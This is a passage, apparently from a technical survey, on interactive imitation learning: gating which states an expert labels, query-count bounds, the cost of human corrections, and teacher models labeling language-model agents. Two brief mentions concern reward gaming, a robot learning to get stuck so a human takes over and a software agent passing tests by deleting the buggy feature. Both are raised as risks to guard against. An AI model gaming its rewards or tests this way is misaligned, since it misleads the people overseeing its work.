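When the ensemble agrees on the wrong action, the expert is not asked to correct it. Haridas and colleagues occasionally saw such confident mistakes, and warn that they can cause a cycle in which the learner fails, receives no relevant label and fails again. They suggest this may be why 30 of the 50 rounds failed in similar ways in one run that began without any data. Copies fine-tuned from the same language model may be particularly prone to this problem because they can share the same errors. A series of similar failures with few requests for help is a sign of it. If a test suite identifies failed episodes, the expert can label some steps from them regardless of the steps' scores.

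The opposite mistake is to spend labels on states where the expert's own choice varies. If the expert is equally likely to run the tests or read the documentation first, a well-trained learner gives each action a probability of 50%. A score based on the entropy of the learner's prediction therefore stays high however many labels the learner receives.

An ensemble can help separate this noise from a lack of data. One way is to subtract the average entropy of the copies' individual predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. If all four copies give each action 50%, both entropies are 0.69 and the difference is 0. If two copies are certain of one action and two are certain of the other, the average prediction is still 50% each, but the individual entropies are 0, so the difference is 0.69. More labels can resolve only the second case. Another check is to show the expert a few states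 twice without telling her. If her answers often differ, the scores for those states may reflect her own variation.

Gates can also select many nearly identical states. One fruitless 29-turn search might supply 29 of the highest scores, although the learner would gain almost as much from a few labels. In SafeDAgger's racing simulator, which runs at 30 steps per second, 500 consecutive states cover only about 17 seconds of driving. Counting the episodes that the labels came from reveals the problem, and limiting the number of labels per episode prevents it. A limit of five would spread 500 labels over at least 100 episodes. A higher limit may make sense for software agents, since an expert who has read a long episode can label several steps with little extra reading.

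A fixed threshold can also use up the budget too early, because a weak first policy is uncertain almost everywhere and most of its states may go to the expert. Setting aside 100 labels for each of five rounds, with a new threshold each time, avoids this. Hoque and colleagues similarly suggest that ThriftyDAgger's target could change over time, for example by being set higher in training than in later use.

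### Random selection with the same number of labels

A gate is worth using only if it does better than choosing states at random. Haridas and colleagues tested this in a car-racing game, with five runs per setting. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the learner completed a lap within ten rounds.

| Share of states labeled | DADAgger, 10 passes | DADAgger, 25 passes | Random selection |
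|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gate's clearest advantage was at 20%, where it succeeded in all five runs with either number of passes. The paper reports p < 0.003, but Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.08 for five successes out of five against two out of five, or 0.02 if both DADAgger settings are pooled. The results at 10% are harder to interpret because the text says random selection failed entirely, while the table gives it a 40% success rate.

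The other evidence is no stronger. SafeDAgger beat random selection, but its expert also took over during data collection. The main comparisons for LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger are with other methods, not random requests, so they don't measure how much the choice of states contributes.

The possible gain from a gate depends on how rare the useful states are. If they make up 5% of visited states, 500 random labels will include about 25 of them, while a perfect gate would find 500. If they make up half, random selection finds about 250, so even a perfect gate can only double the number. Gates can therefore help most once the learner's mistakes are rare. By then, however, more of those mistakes may be confident ones that the gate misses.

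Reserving some labels for random states is useful because a failed gate would otherwise look the same as a learner that no longer needs help. With 500 labels, the gate could choose 400 states, and the other 100 could be drawn at random from the states below the threshold. If the learner is wrong in 3% of those states, the 100 random labels have a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake.

Labels from randomly chosen states can also measure the learner's error rate, as the labels in ordinary DAgger do, if the states are drawn from all visited states, not just those below the threshold. Labels from states the gate selects would overstate the error rate because the gate selects states where mistakes are likely. If the expert disagrees with the learner just as often in random states as in selected ones, the gate is no better than random selection at finding mistakes.

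## How few queries can be proved to suffice

The gates for robots use tuned thresholds and have been tested in experiments, but there is no proof that a given number of labels is enough for them. Such proofs exist for simpler learners, and most use the same idea. The learner keeps every candidate policy that agrees with the labels so far. If all the candidates choose the same action in a new state, the expert's answer wouldn't help to choose between them, so the learner acts without asking. If they differ, the learner asks, and her answer rules some of them out.

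### Finding a threshold with ten labels

Suppose the bug-fixing agent must decide after each edit whether to undo it. The expert undoes an edit if the number of failing tests reaches some fixed threshold. The agent sees between 1 and 999 failures, and the threshold can be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, so there are 1,000 candidate policies. A threshold of 1,000 means that the expert never undoes an edit.

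The agent first asks what the expert would do with 500 failures. If she would undo the edit, the threshold is at most 500, and otherwise it is at least 501, so either answer leaves 500 candidate thresholds. The agent then asks about the middle of the remaining range, which leaves 250, and after ten labels only one candidate is left.

Random labels are much less efficient than chosen ones. To establish that the threshold is exactly 400, the expert has to label both 399 and 400, which takes about 1,500 random labels on average if every number of failures is equally likely. If mistakes in about 1% of states are acceptable, the agent needs about 200 random labels or 7 chosen ones.

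An agent usually can't choose its next state, but it can let states arrive at random and ask for a label only when the remaining candidates disagree. Finding the exact threshold then takes about 13 labels on average, although the agent must still pass through about 1,500 states.

Some sets of candidates allow no such saving. In the example behind Foster and colleagues' per-episode lower bound, the expert treats at most one of 1,000 kinds of project differently. The candidates disagree about every kind she hasn't labeled, and each label that shows the usual treatment rules out only one candidate, so the search can take 1,000 labels. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar limit for one-step tasks. For a run of 10,000 decisions, there is a set of 100 candidates with which any learner that asks fewer than 100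 questions will, in some version of the problem, make at least 100 more mistakes than the best policy in expectation.

### From single decisions to whole episodes

Active learning studies learners that choose which examples to have labeled. It usually assumes that unlabeled examples come from one fixed source, whereas the states in an episode depend on the policy being run. Judah, Fern, Dietterich and Tadepalli (2014) reduced active imitation learning to ordinary active learning so that it could use existing algorithms.

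Forward training shows why such a reduction is possible. Once the policies for steps 1 to t − 1 are fixed, the agent can run them any number of times without the expert. The states it reaches at step t come from a fixed distribution, and an active learner can choose which of them the expert labels.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, report that an error rate below ε requires on the order of H log(H³/ε) labels, down from H³/ε in an earlier analysis that used whole demonstrations. With H = 100 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants, the number of labels falls from 10 million to about 1,600, or 16 for each step.

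The result assumes that the expert is realizable and almost deterministic, and that the candidate policies have a finite VC dimension. With two actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the candidates can produce every combination of answers. A finite VC dimension alone doesn't guarantee a logarithmic number of queries, because the project example has a VC dimension of 1 and still needs a label for each kind. The figure of 1,600 is therefore plausible only when each decision resembles the threshold problem.

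### An expert whose answers vary

Binary search fails badly if the expert makes a slip. Suppose her threshold is 400, but she answers the first question, about 500 failures, wrongly. The search discards the true threshold and ends at 501. The agent then makes the wrong choice in all 101 states from 400 to 500, and never asks about them again. If 5% of her answers are slips, a search with ten labels has a 40% chance of including at least one. If her slips are independent, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance that the search goes wrong to 7%, but uses 30 labels.

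Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, RAVIOLI, tolerates slips by the expert because it estimates the probability of each of her actions instead of discarding every model that contradicts a label. It keeps all the models whose predictions are close enough to its own on the labeled states, and queries the expert if one of them might rank a different action from its own as most likely. The expert's margin in a state is the probability of her most likely action minus that of the next most likely.

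For example, if RAVIOLI estimates an 80% probability that the expert would undo an edit and a 20% probability that the expert would keep it, the margin is 0.6. If the plausible models change this margin by at most 0.3, they all give undoing the edit a higher probability than keeping it, so RAVIOLI doesn't query the expert. It does query the expert if they can change the margin by 0.7, because the plausible models might then disagree about which action is more likely.

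The query count depends on g, the smallest margin that the expert has in the states her favourite actions lead to. Leaving out constants and logarithms of the number of episodes, Sekhari and colleagues bound the total number of queries by

H² D log B / g²

where B is the number of candidate models for each step. D is the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest list of states where, at each new state, some model can still be clearly wrong after nearly matching the truth on all the earlier ones. The total reward lost over all episodes has the same bound without D. Each visit by the noiseless expert to a state with a smaller margin adds about H to both.

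With H = 100, D = 10, log B = 5 and g = 0.5, the query bound is 2 million. This is fewer queries than labeling every step only if the learner runs more than 20,000 episodes. The guarantee shows that the number of queries can stop growing with the number of episodes, but it doesn't give a practical budget.

The margin condition applies only to states that a noiseless expert, who always takes her favourite action, would visit. For example, a driver may be confident in ordinary traffic but unsure what to do in a skid she would never cause. Her hesitation in the skid doesn't weaken the bound, whereas a direct application of DAgger's analysis would require her to be confident there too.

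Sekhari and colleagues also prove that, when the expert is noisy, a learner that cannot query the expert can need a number of demonstrations that grows as 2^H. For example, an expert who takes the right action 80% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about once in 5 billion episodes, so her demonstrations almost never show the states that follow a long run of right actions. An interactive learner can reach those states itself and query the expert there.

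Sekhari and colleagues compare the learner with an expert who never slips, while Foster and colleagues compare it with the expert as she actually performs, slips included. This difference explains why Sekhari and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Foster and colleagues' finding that an expert's randomness is not in itself a reason to prefer interaction.

### Deferring when the leading hypotheses differ

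RAVIOLI can start a new episode after a mistake, but some tasks offer no restart. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client. Their imitator begins with a list of hypotheses about the expert's policy and a prior weight for each. Whenever the expert acts, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it does the following:

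1. Rank the hypotheses by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use the remaining probability to let the expert choose.

Suppose two hypotheses about the expert remain. One gives running the tests a probability of 70% and reading the documentation 30%, and the other gives each 50%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it runs the tests 50% of the time, reads the documentation 30% of the time, and lets the expert choose the remaining 20% of the time. If both hypotheses gave each action 50%, the imitator would never ask, because they would agree on how random the expert's choice is. A gate based on entropy can still ask in that case,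 because it responds to the randomness itself.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the query probabilities q_t satisfy

expected Σ q_t³ ≤ A(24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of actions and w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The true hypothesis always remains among the leading ones with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious but weakens the bound on queries.

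Another of their theorems, on safety, shows that the imitator is unlikely to cause an event if the expert would be extremely unlikely to cause it. However, the expert's probability has to be too small for the theorem to certify a real system. With two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the bound on the event's probability falls below 1 only if the expert would cause it with a probability below about 10^−7,400.

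The imitator did much better in a simulation than its bounds guarantee. It recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who left if its recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. It started with about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried the expert an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. About 12,300 steps in each run called for a recommendation, so it queried the expert on about 4% of them. With equal prior weights, the bound on the sum of cubed probabilities would be about 2 × 10^50, although that sum can't exceed 32,768, the number of steps.

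### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that acts in a single run without restarts, where any action may cause irreparable harm. The agent can ask an expert, called a mentor, for help. The paper bounds how much less likely the agent is than the mentor to complete the run without a catastrophe. The aim is for both this gap and the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor to approach zero as the run gets longer.

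They assume that similar states carry similar risks, so that copying the mentor's action from a state at distance r changes the probability of catastrophe by at most Lr, for some constant L. Even so, they prove that the aim is impossible in general. Their proof divides the possible states into many sections, where the safe action in one section gives no information about the safe actions in the others.

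Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the agent can ask 1,000 questions during a run of a million steps. At least 90% of the sections never receive a label, so the agent has to guess there. A wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but the agent makes hundreds of thousands of them. Its chance of completing the run is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would be certain to complete it.

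The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner can learn. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, such a learner proposes an action, and the agent finds the nearest labeled state where the mentor chose that action. If this state is too far away, the agent asks the mentor. The online learner limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm each can cause.

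Even thresholds can be unlearnable in this sense. If a threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, an adversary who chooses the states can always pick a state in the middle of the range where the threshold could still lie, so the learner can keep making mistakes forever. Plaut and colleagues exclude this case by requiring either a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force, or a finite VC dimension and enough randomness in the states.

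Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to earning reward. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows her own path. Many earlier analyses compare the two only on the states the agent reaches, so an agent that wrecks its car can count as successful if nobody could do better after the crash. They prove that the average reward lost per step and the share of steps with queries both approach zero.

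The number of queries depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table gives the main term of each bound for avoiding catastrophe over a million steps, without constants or logarithms.

| n | Queries in the 2024 bound | Queries in the 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 1,000 | 997,000 | 993,000 |

A language model's internal representation often has thousands of dimensions. If the agent measured distance in that space, the guarantee would allow it to query the expert at nearly every step.

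### A falling query rate and a fixed budget

The total number of queries can grow without limit even if the query rate falls to zero. For n = 1, the 2025 bound grows as M^(3/4), where M is the number of steps in the run. It allows 1,000 queries in 10,000 steps (10%) and about 32,000 in a million (3%). Under this bound, a budget of 500 labels would last for about 4,000 steps, or 40 of the bug-fixing agent's episodes.

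Cohen and colleagues' bound also allows infinitely many queries. If the query probability at step t is 1/√t, the cubes of these probabilities sum to only about 2.6 over all steps, yet the expected number of queries is about 200 in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

One component of the later algorithm by Plaut and colleagues does accept a budget. It asks at each step with probability k/M, so that the expected number of queries is k. If the mentor is realizable, there are two actions and the states are random enough, the expected number of mistakes is of order

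(M/k) d log k

where d is the VC dimension. With M = 10,000, k = 500 and d = 5, this comes to about 620 mistakes, or 6% of steps, and doubling the budget reduces it to about 350. This component chooses the steps at random, without checking for disagreement, so the actual number of queries varies. If 500 is a strict limit, setting k to 450 keeps the chance of exceeding it below 1%.

Even a limited number of mistakes can include a catastrophic one, so the full algorithm must also ask the expert in every unfamiliar state. Nobody knows in advance how many such states there will be.

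In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) work with a fixed number of whole demonstrations. Their method infers the rewards behind the expert's behaviour. It starts each demonstration from the state expected to reveal the most about where the learner's current policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward. They aim for a policy that, with a chosen probability, loses no more than a chosen amount of reward.

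If the demonstrations run out first, the learner can still estimate its probability of meeting that standard. However, the method assumes that the number of states is finite, that the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to each action, and that the expert's reliability is known. These assumptions suit the small grid worlds used in the experiments much better than a software project.

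### Applying the results to people and neural networks

Almost all these guarantees require realizability, meaning that the expert's policy is among the learner's candidates. A human expert's policy often isn't, and the learner may then discard the closest candidate with high confidence. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, analyse interactive learning without this assumption and prove improvements over behaviour cloning. But without realizability, agreement among the remaining candidates no longer proves that a label is unnecessary.

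Finding every neural network that fits the labels is also impractical. Sekhari and colleagues say their method is computationally efficient only for simple classes, such as linear functions. In their experiments on balancing a pole on a cart, they approximated the query rule by repeatedly fitting a network with four hidden neurons. The method matched DAgger with far fewer queries but took more rounds. An ensemble approximates the rule with less computation, but its members are only a small sample of the networks that fit the labels, so their agreement doesn't prove that the rest agree.

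The number of labels needed also depends on how often the expert is available. The ten-label search requires her to answer each question before the agent chooses the next. If she answers in three sittings, 27 labels suffice. Nine evenly spaced questions reduce 1,000 candidates to 100, nine more reduce them to 10, and the last nine leave one. Two sittings require 62 labels, and a single sitting requires all 999.

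RAVIOLI suits an expert who labels finished episodes, because it requests labels after acting and uses them only from the next episode onwards. Cohen and colleagues' imitator and both catastrophe-avoiding agents need an answer before they act, so labels on recorded episodes would come too late to protect them from an irreversible mistake.

If the budget runs out early, the learner can often still detect when it needs help, but the expert can no longer give it. The table shows what each method can do in that case.

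| Method | What the proof bounds | What the learner can do without more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search for a threshold | The number of labels | Use any remaining candidate; after seven labels, it is wrong in at most 7 of the 999 states |
| Judah and colleagues' reduction | The number of labels for a given error rate | Use the policies learned so far, although later steps may have none if training follows the order of the task |
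| RAVIOLI | Queries and total reward lost | Act where the plausible models agree, and stop elsewhere |
| Cohen and colleagues' imitator | Query probabilities and the probability of bad events | Act until the random draw calls for the expert, then stop |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent | Queries and the added risk of catastrophe | Act in familiar states, and stop in unfamiliar ones |

Stopping is safe only in some tasks. The bug-fixing agent can leave a project unfinished, but a car can't stop choosing actions at 60 miles per hour. Cohen and colleagues' imitator could keep going by scaling up its action probabilities until they add up to 1. In the example with two hypotheses, it would run the tests 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. But it would be acting in the situations it was designed to leave to the expert, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

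## How people give labels and what it costs them

The action a human expert gives for a state depends on whether she is controlling the system or watching a recording of it, and the effort it takes her depends largely on how much she has to read or watch first. The proofs instead treat the expert as a function that returns an action for any state, and they assume that every label takes the same effort.

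### Labeling a finished episode

A person who labels a recorded episode never sees what would have happened if the robot had followed her label. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested how much this matters. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from three others on a table. Each first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then added either 40 more demonstrations or labels on 40 of the robot's own episodes, in two rounds of 20. To label an episode, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved.

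The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, compared with about 40% for those trained with DAgger. Each student did both versions in a session of about two hours, which works out to just over a minute per episode, including practice.

Five of the students then gave five more demonstrations each and tried to reproduce their own movements with the mouse. The correlation between the demonstrated movements and the mouse labels was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for moving the arm in and out. For in-and-out movement, the labels therefore account for only about 5% of the variation in the demonstrations.

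Poor labels may not explain the whole gap. The robot's own episodes also reached awkward positions from which it had to back up or turn sharply, and those movements are harder to learn. In simulated mazes with a program as the expert, DAgger did better than demonstrations with a simple linear learner but not with a flexible one. Making 30% of the labels random slowed both methods, but both kept improving. Random errors therefore average out with enough data, though 60 episodes may be too few. This does not apply to a student who misjudges distances in the same direction every time, because those errors are not random.

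The result probably overstates the problem for software agents, because an expert can type the command she would run instead of translating a hand movement into a mouse gesture. But she still doesn't see the command's output, which might have changed her mind.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) so that people would label only while they were in control. In ordinary DAgger with shared control, a driver's steering sometimes takes effect and sometimes doesn't, which feels like a delay in the car and can make her overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, the driver watches the learner drive, takes the wheel when she judges the situation unsafe, and hands back control once the car is safe again. HG-DAgger adds only her own actions to the training data.

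In the test, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from the same 10,000 labels and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behaviour cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the human's share of control fell from 85% to 44%. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay made the human's labels worse.

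Kelly and colleagues also drove a real car past simulated obstacles for about a kilometre per method. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's policy collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. No collisions in one kilometre is compatible with a true rate as high as three per kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues say the sample is too small to be conclusive.

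An expert who decides when to intervene has to watch the robot constantly and react quickly. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that this ties one expert to one robot. Its method instead calls the expert when the measured contact forces differ from the predicted ones. Machine-run gates such as LazyDAgger's are also meant to free the expert from constant watching.

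People also tend to step in late. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robot arms in 24 training runs. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not the person took over. People tended to take over after the estimated value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen for a while, so they were reacting to a lack of progress.

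If a bug-fixing agent opens the wrong file at step 12 and searches it for 29 steps, a supervisor might take over at step 41. Her correction would show how to abandon a long search, but not which file to open at step 12. In robotics, the system in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) addresses this problem by letting the operator return the robot to any point in the last five seconds and correct it from there. A software agent's supervisor could go back much further if the system saves the project's files at every step.

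The other remedy is to show the person what the robot is about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) displayed the next 1.5 seconds of planned motion in a headset. With five correction episodes per condition, average success was 70.3% with one type of policy and 76.9% with another, compared with 44.0% and 57.8% for HG-DAgger. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preview, because the new method also trained the policy to prefer each correction to the motion it replaced. But early corrections did change what the robots learned, since robots trained on late corrections made about ten times as many unnecessary recovery movements as those trained on early ones.

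### Five ways to give a judgement

An expert can label an episode by naming actions, taking control, marking the first wrong step, or judging the episode as a whole.

| Judgement | What it teaches | What she must read or watch first | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action for one state | Her choice in that state | Everything before that step | She never sees the result, and the learner may already have been right |
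| Short correction | How to get out of one kind of trouble | Everything up to the correction | It may start too late, and the learner may copy the recovery when it isn't needed |
| Full takeover | How to recover and then finish the task | Everything up to the takeover | Many of her actions are in states that the learner would not reach alone |
| First wrong step | Where the episode went wrong, and that the earlier steps were acceptable | Everything up to the mistake, and often more to confirm it | It doesn't show what to do instead, and hindsight can make a reasonable choice look wrong |
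| Verdict on the episode | Whether the result was acceptable | Sometimes only the result | It doesn't show which step was responsible |

An expert who marks the first wrong step can easily add a label for the correct action. By the time she finds that the agent went wrong at step 12, she has already read what she needs to name the right file. If the mistake leaves a lasting trace, such as a bad edit that stays in the code, she can find it by binary search, checking the files at most seven times in a 100-step episode.

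A verdict contains much less information. It distinguishes only success from failure, whereas the first wrong step in a 100-step episode has 100 possible positions. Learning from verdicts therefore tends to take many episodes. In *π*0.6*, the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes how to turn them into training data for single actions:

1. People mark each episode as a success or a failure.
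2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. If the prediction improves enough after an action, the system tags that action as good, and otherwise as bad. It always tags human corrections as good.
4. The policy trains on all the actions together with their tags. When it runs, it receives the "good" tag.

In one test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where its first policy often failed. Two rounds of 600 episodes, with verdicts but no corrections, raised its success rate to 97%. Someone who can judge only 100 episodes may not get a similar gain.

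### What a takeover implies about the steps around it

A takeover is also evidence about the steps the robot chose. The person probably disliked something the robot had just done, and she had no strong objection to the steps she let pass. HG-DAgger uses this evidence only to set its doubt threshold, not to train the policy. In simulation, a car that started above that threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as one that started below it.

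Other methods use takeovers to judge the robot's actions. The system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) treats the steps just before a takeover as lower quality and prioritizes the human's steps. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, which gives the robot a negative reward when a takeover starts. RLIF doesn't need the human's own actions to be nearly optimal, because it learns from her decision to intervene. *MILE* (2025) models the person's decision at every step, so it also learns from her decisions not to intervene.

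When a supervisor takes over late, these methods can penalise the wrong steps. If the mistake happens at step 12 and the supervisor takes over at step 41, a rule that penalises the five steps before the takeover misses it.

Rewarding the robot for following corrections carries a different risk because the robot could learn to get stuck so that a human takes over. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, also called Q-OIL, adds a bonus to steps under human control. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass some of that bonus back to the steps before the takeover. Their method therefore keeps two estimates of value and uses the one without the bonus to predict future reward. When they used a single estimate, performance fell as the bonus grew.

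There is less agreement on what to do with the rest of the episode after a correction. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ends the episode as soon as the correction is complete. The robot might never reach the later states on its own, and stopping early leaves more of the budget for the early parts of the task, which the robot has to get right first. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) instead keeps the whole episode and gives extra weight to the human's steps. This worked better than training on whole episodes without the extra weight or on the human's steps alone. The two projects used different robots and tasks, so neither result refutes the other.

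### Hours of correction in robot projects

Corrections can be a much better use of an operator's time than demonstrations. Hu and colleagues asked operators to correct the robot by bringing it back to a familiar position and then completing the current part of the task. With five hours of data, including the initial demonstrations, their robot put a shirt on a hanger and hung it up in 78.3% of 60 trials. Earlier systems reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of demonstrations and about 64% with 116 hours.

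That comparison involves different robots and models. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues report that the method needed at most half as much data as demonstrations alone and outperformed HG-DAgger. They attribute the gain to retries. For example, a robot that completes a step 60% of the time, and can always return to a familiar position after failing, succeeds 84% of the time with two attempts and 94% with three.

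The five hours include only recorded data, not all the time an operator worked. Episodes that succeeded without help didn't count towards the human budget, although somebody had to be ready to intervene.

Other projects report their effort in different units. The box-folding robot in *Scalable Behavior Cloning* scored 24% before corrections, and each round added 1 to 1.5 hours of data. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) used 60 corrected episodes per task in each of two rounds, for folding a box and hanging up a jacket. For box assembly, Physical Intelligence collected 600 episodes without help and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. The robot had ten minutes to assemble a box, so supervising the 360 corrected episodes could have taken up to 60 hours per round. After the second round, the robot folded and labeled about 90% of the boxes within the time limit. The number of boxes per hour fell after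 the first round, then doubled after the second, so one disappointing round is not a good reason to stop.

### Reading time and labeling time

For someone who labels recorded episodes, a simple model of the cost is

minutes per episode = reading time + number of labels × minutes per label

Suppose the expert takes 10 seconds to read one step of the bug-fixing agent's work and 30 seconds to give a label. To label step 60, she first reads the 59 earlier steps, which takes 9.8 minutes, and the label brings the total to 10.3 minutes. To label steps 60 to 64, she reads 63 steps in 10.5 minutes and spends 2.5 minutes on the labels, for a total of 13 minutes. Labeling five consecutive steps therefore takes only 26% longer than labeling one. Labeling step 60 in five different episodes would take about 52 minutes.

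Neighbouring states resemble each other, so the four extra labels are less useful than four labels from new episodes. But the four take 2.7 minutes in total, while a new episode takes 10.3. They are worth giving if together they help the learner at least about a quarter as much as one label in a new episode. That seems likely if the agent does something different at each step, but unlikely if it repeats the same search.

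The number of labels per episode also changes the cost ratio, C. If the expert would need 20 seconds to perform a step herself, C is 31 with one label per episode and 7.8 with five. A comparison between demonstrations and on-policy labels can therefore favour either, depending on how many labels the expert gives for each episode she reads.

If episodes of similar length take 10 minutes with one label and 14 minutes with six, each label takes 0.8 minutes and reading the episode takes 9.2 minutes. These timings are invented, but anyone can measure their own in an afternoon.

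Reading time matters more as agents take on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even if reading a record of the work took a tenth as long as doing it, an expert would spend more than an hour and a half on such an episode before labeling its last step. She could read a summary instead, but it might leave out the mistake she was looking for.

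### Labellers who disagree or tire

Two competent people can solve the same problem in different ways. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the people and the robots they had trained both succeeded about 70–80% of the time, but they often chose different actions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A learner that copies both approaches may switch between them partway through a task.

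Having two people label the same 50 states gives a rough measure of how much labelers disagree. If they agree on 40 of them, a learner that copied one person perfectly would still disagree with the other about 20% of the time, so a measured error rate of 20% might include no real mistakes. Majority voting helps with occasional slips, but not when each person consistently follows a different rule. A written procedure works better in that case, and the box-folding project collected ten hours of its demonstrations under stricter instructions. *RaC*'s rule of recovering first and then correcting also makes different operators' data more alike.

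A tired supervisor is harder to notice because she may intervene less, and takeovers would also fall if the learner were improving. Testing the policy without any help distinguishes the two. For labels on recorded episodes, the expert can answer a few of the same questions at the start and end of a session to check whether her answers change. Mixing episodes from different policies in each session keeps a policy from looking worse just because she labeled its episodes last.

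### When the learner outdoes the person

As a learner improves, the expert's mistakes account for a larger share of their disagreements. Suppose each decision has two options and the expert chooses wrongly 5% of the time, independently of the learner. If the learner is wrong 20% of the time, the expert is wrong in 17% of their disagreements. If the learner is wrong only 2% of the time, the expert is wrong in 72% of them. Training on the expert's answers where the two disagree would then mostly replace right actions with wrong ones.

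Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs of this in their recordings. By their estimates, the corrections were worse than demonstrations from the same kind of people, and the final policies' actions were at least as good as the human's in the same states. The estimates came from a robot policy trained by reinforcement learning, so they may favour the way such policies do the task. But the training results were consistent with the estimates. When four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, did worse than Q-OIL, which also learns from whether the task succeeded.

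Physical Intelligence similarly concluded that its operators disrupt the task when they take over, and that even experts can't give corrections of consistent quality or use them to teach subtler aspects of the task, such as speed. The company therefore uses corrections for large mistakes and relies on the robot's own practice for the rest. In a laundry test without corrections, two rounds of 300 episodes increased the number of items folded per hour by 50%.

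At that stage, the expert's time is better spent judging the agent's results than supplying actions, as long as she can recognise a good result that she couldn't have produced herself. For repaired software, a test suite can do part of the judging, but she would still have to decide whether the new code is readable and whether the agent passed the tests by deleting the feature that contained the bug.

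## What experiments with language-model agents show about spending expert effort

A stronger language model can also act as the expert. Its use can be measured in dollars or tokens, so researchers can collect thousands of answers, divide the same budget in different ways and compare the resulting agents. They have done this with agents that repair software, search for answers, type commands into a terminal, browse websites and solve puzzles. The expert in all these experiments was a teacher model, not a person.

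### The loop for an agent that calls tools

At each turn, the learner writes some reasoning and one or more tool calls. A program called a harness runs the calls and adds their output to the text. As before, the state is all the text so far, but an action is now one complete turn, and the horizon counts turns. To label a state, the teacher reads the same text and writes the turn it would have taken. The learner then trains to predict that turn token by token (a token is a word or part of one), with its own earlier turns used only as context.

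Such a label can include the teacher's reasoning as well as an action. For example, if the agent has opened the wrong file, the teacher may explain why the bug must be elsewhere before giving the command that opens the right one.

A teacher needs only the transcript to label a single turn. To take over from the learner, it also needs the files as the learner left them, and the transcript may not show these because the learner can change files without printing them. The system therefore has to save the files at every turn or replay the learner's commands.

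### Copying the teacher's words or scoring the learner's

On-policy distillation also trains the learner on states it has reached itself, but the teacher writes nothing. The learner writes the turn, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The score of a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(learner's probability)

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Suppose the learner names the wrong file, having given that choice a probability of 60%, while the teacher gives it 5%. The score is −2.5, so the learner becomes less likely to name that file. But the score doesn't show which file is right, and the right file gets a positive score only if the learner happens to name it. In DAgger, the teacher's label names the right file.

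Distillation also needs the teacher's probabilities. A person can't supply these, and many companies don't release them for the models they sell access to. A weak learner is another problem, according to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, because its early episodes often go wrong quickly and the teacher then scores text from situations that don't lead to a solution.

### A teacher label at every turn

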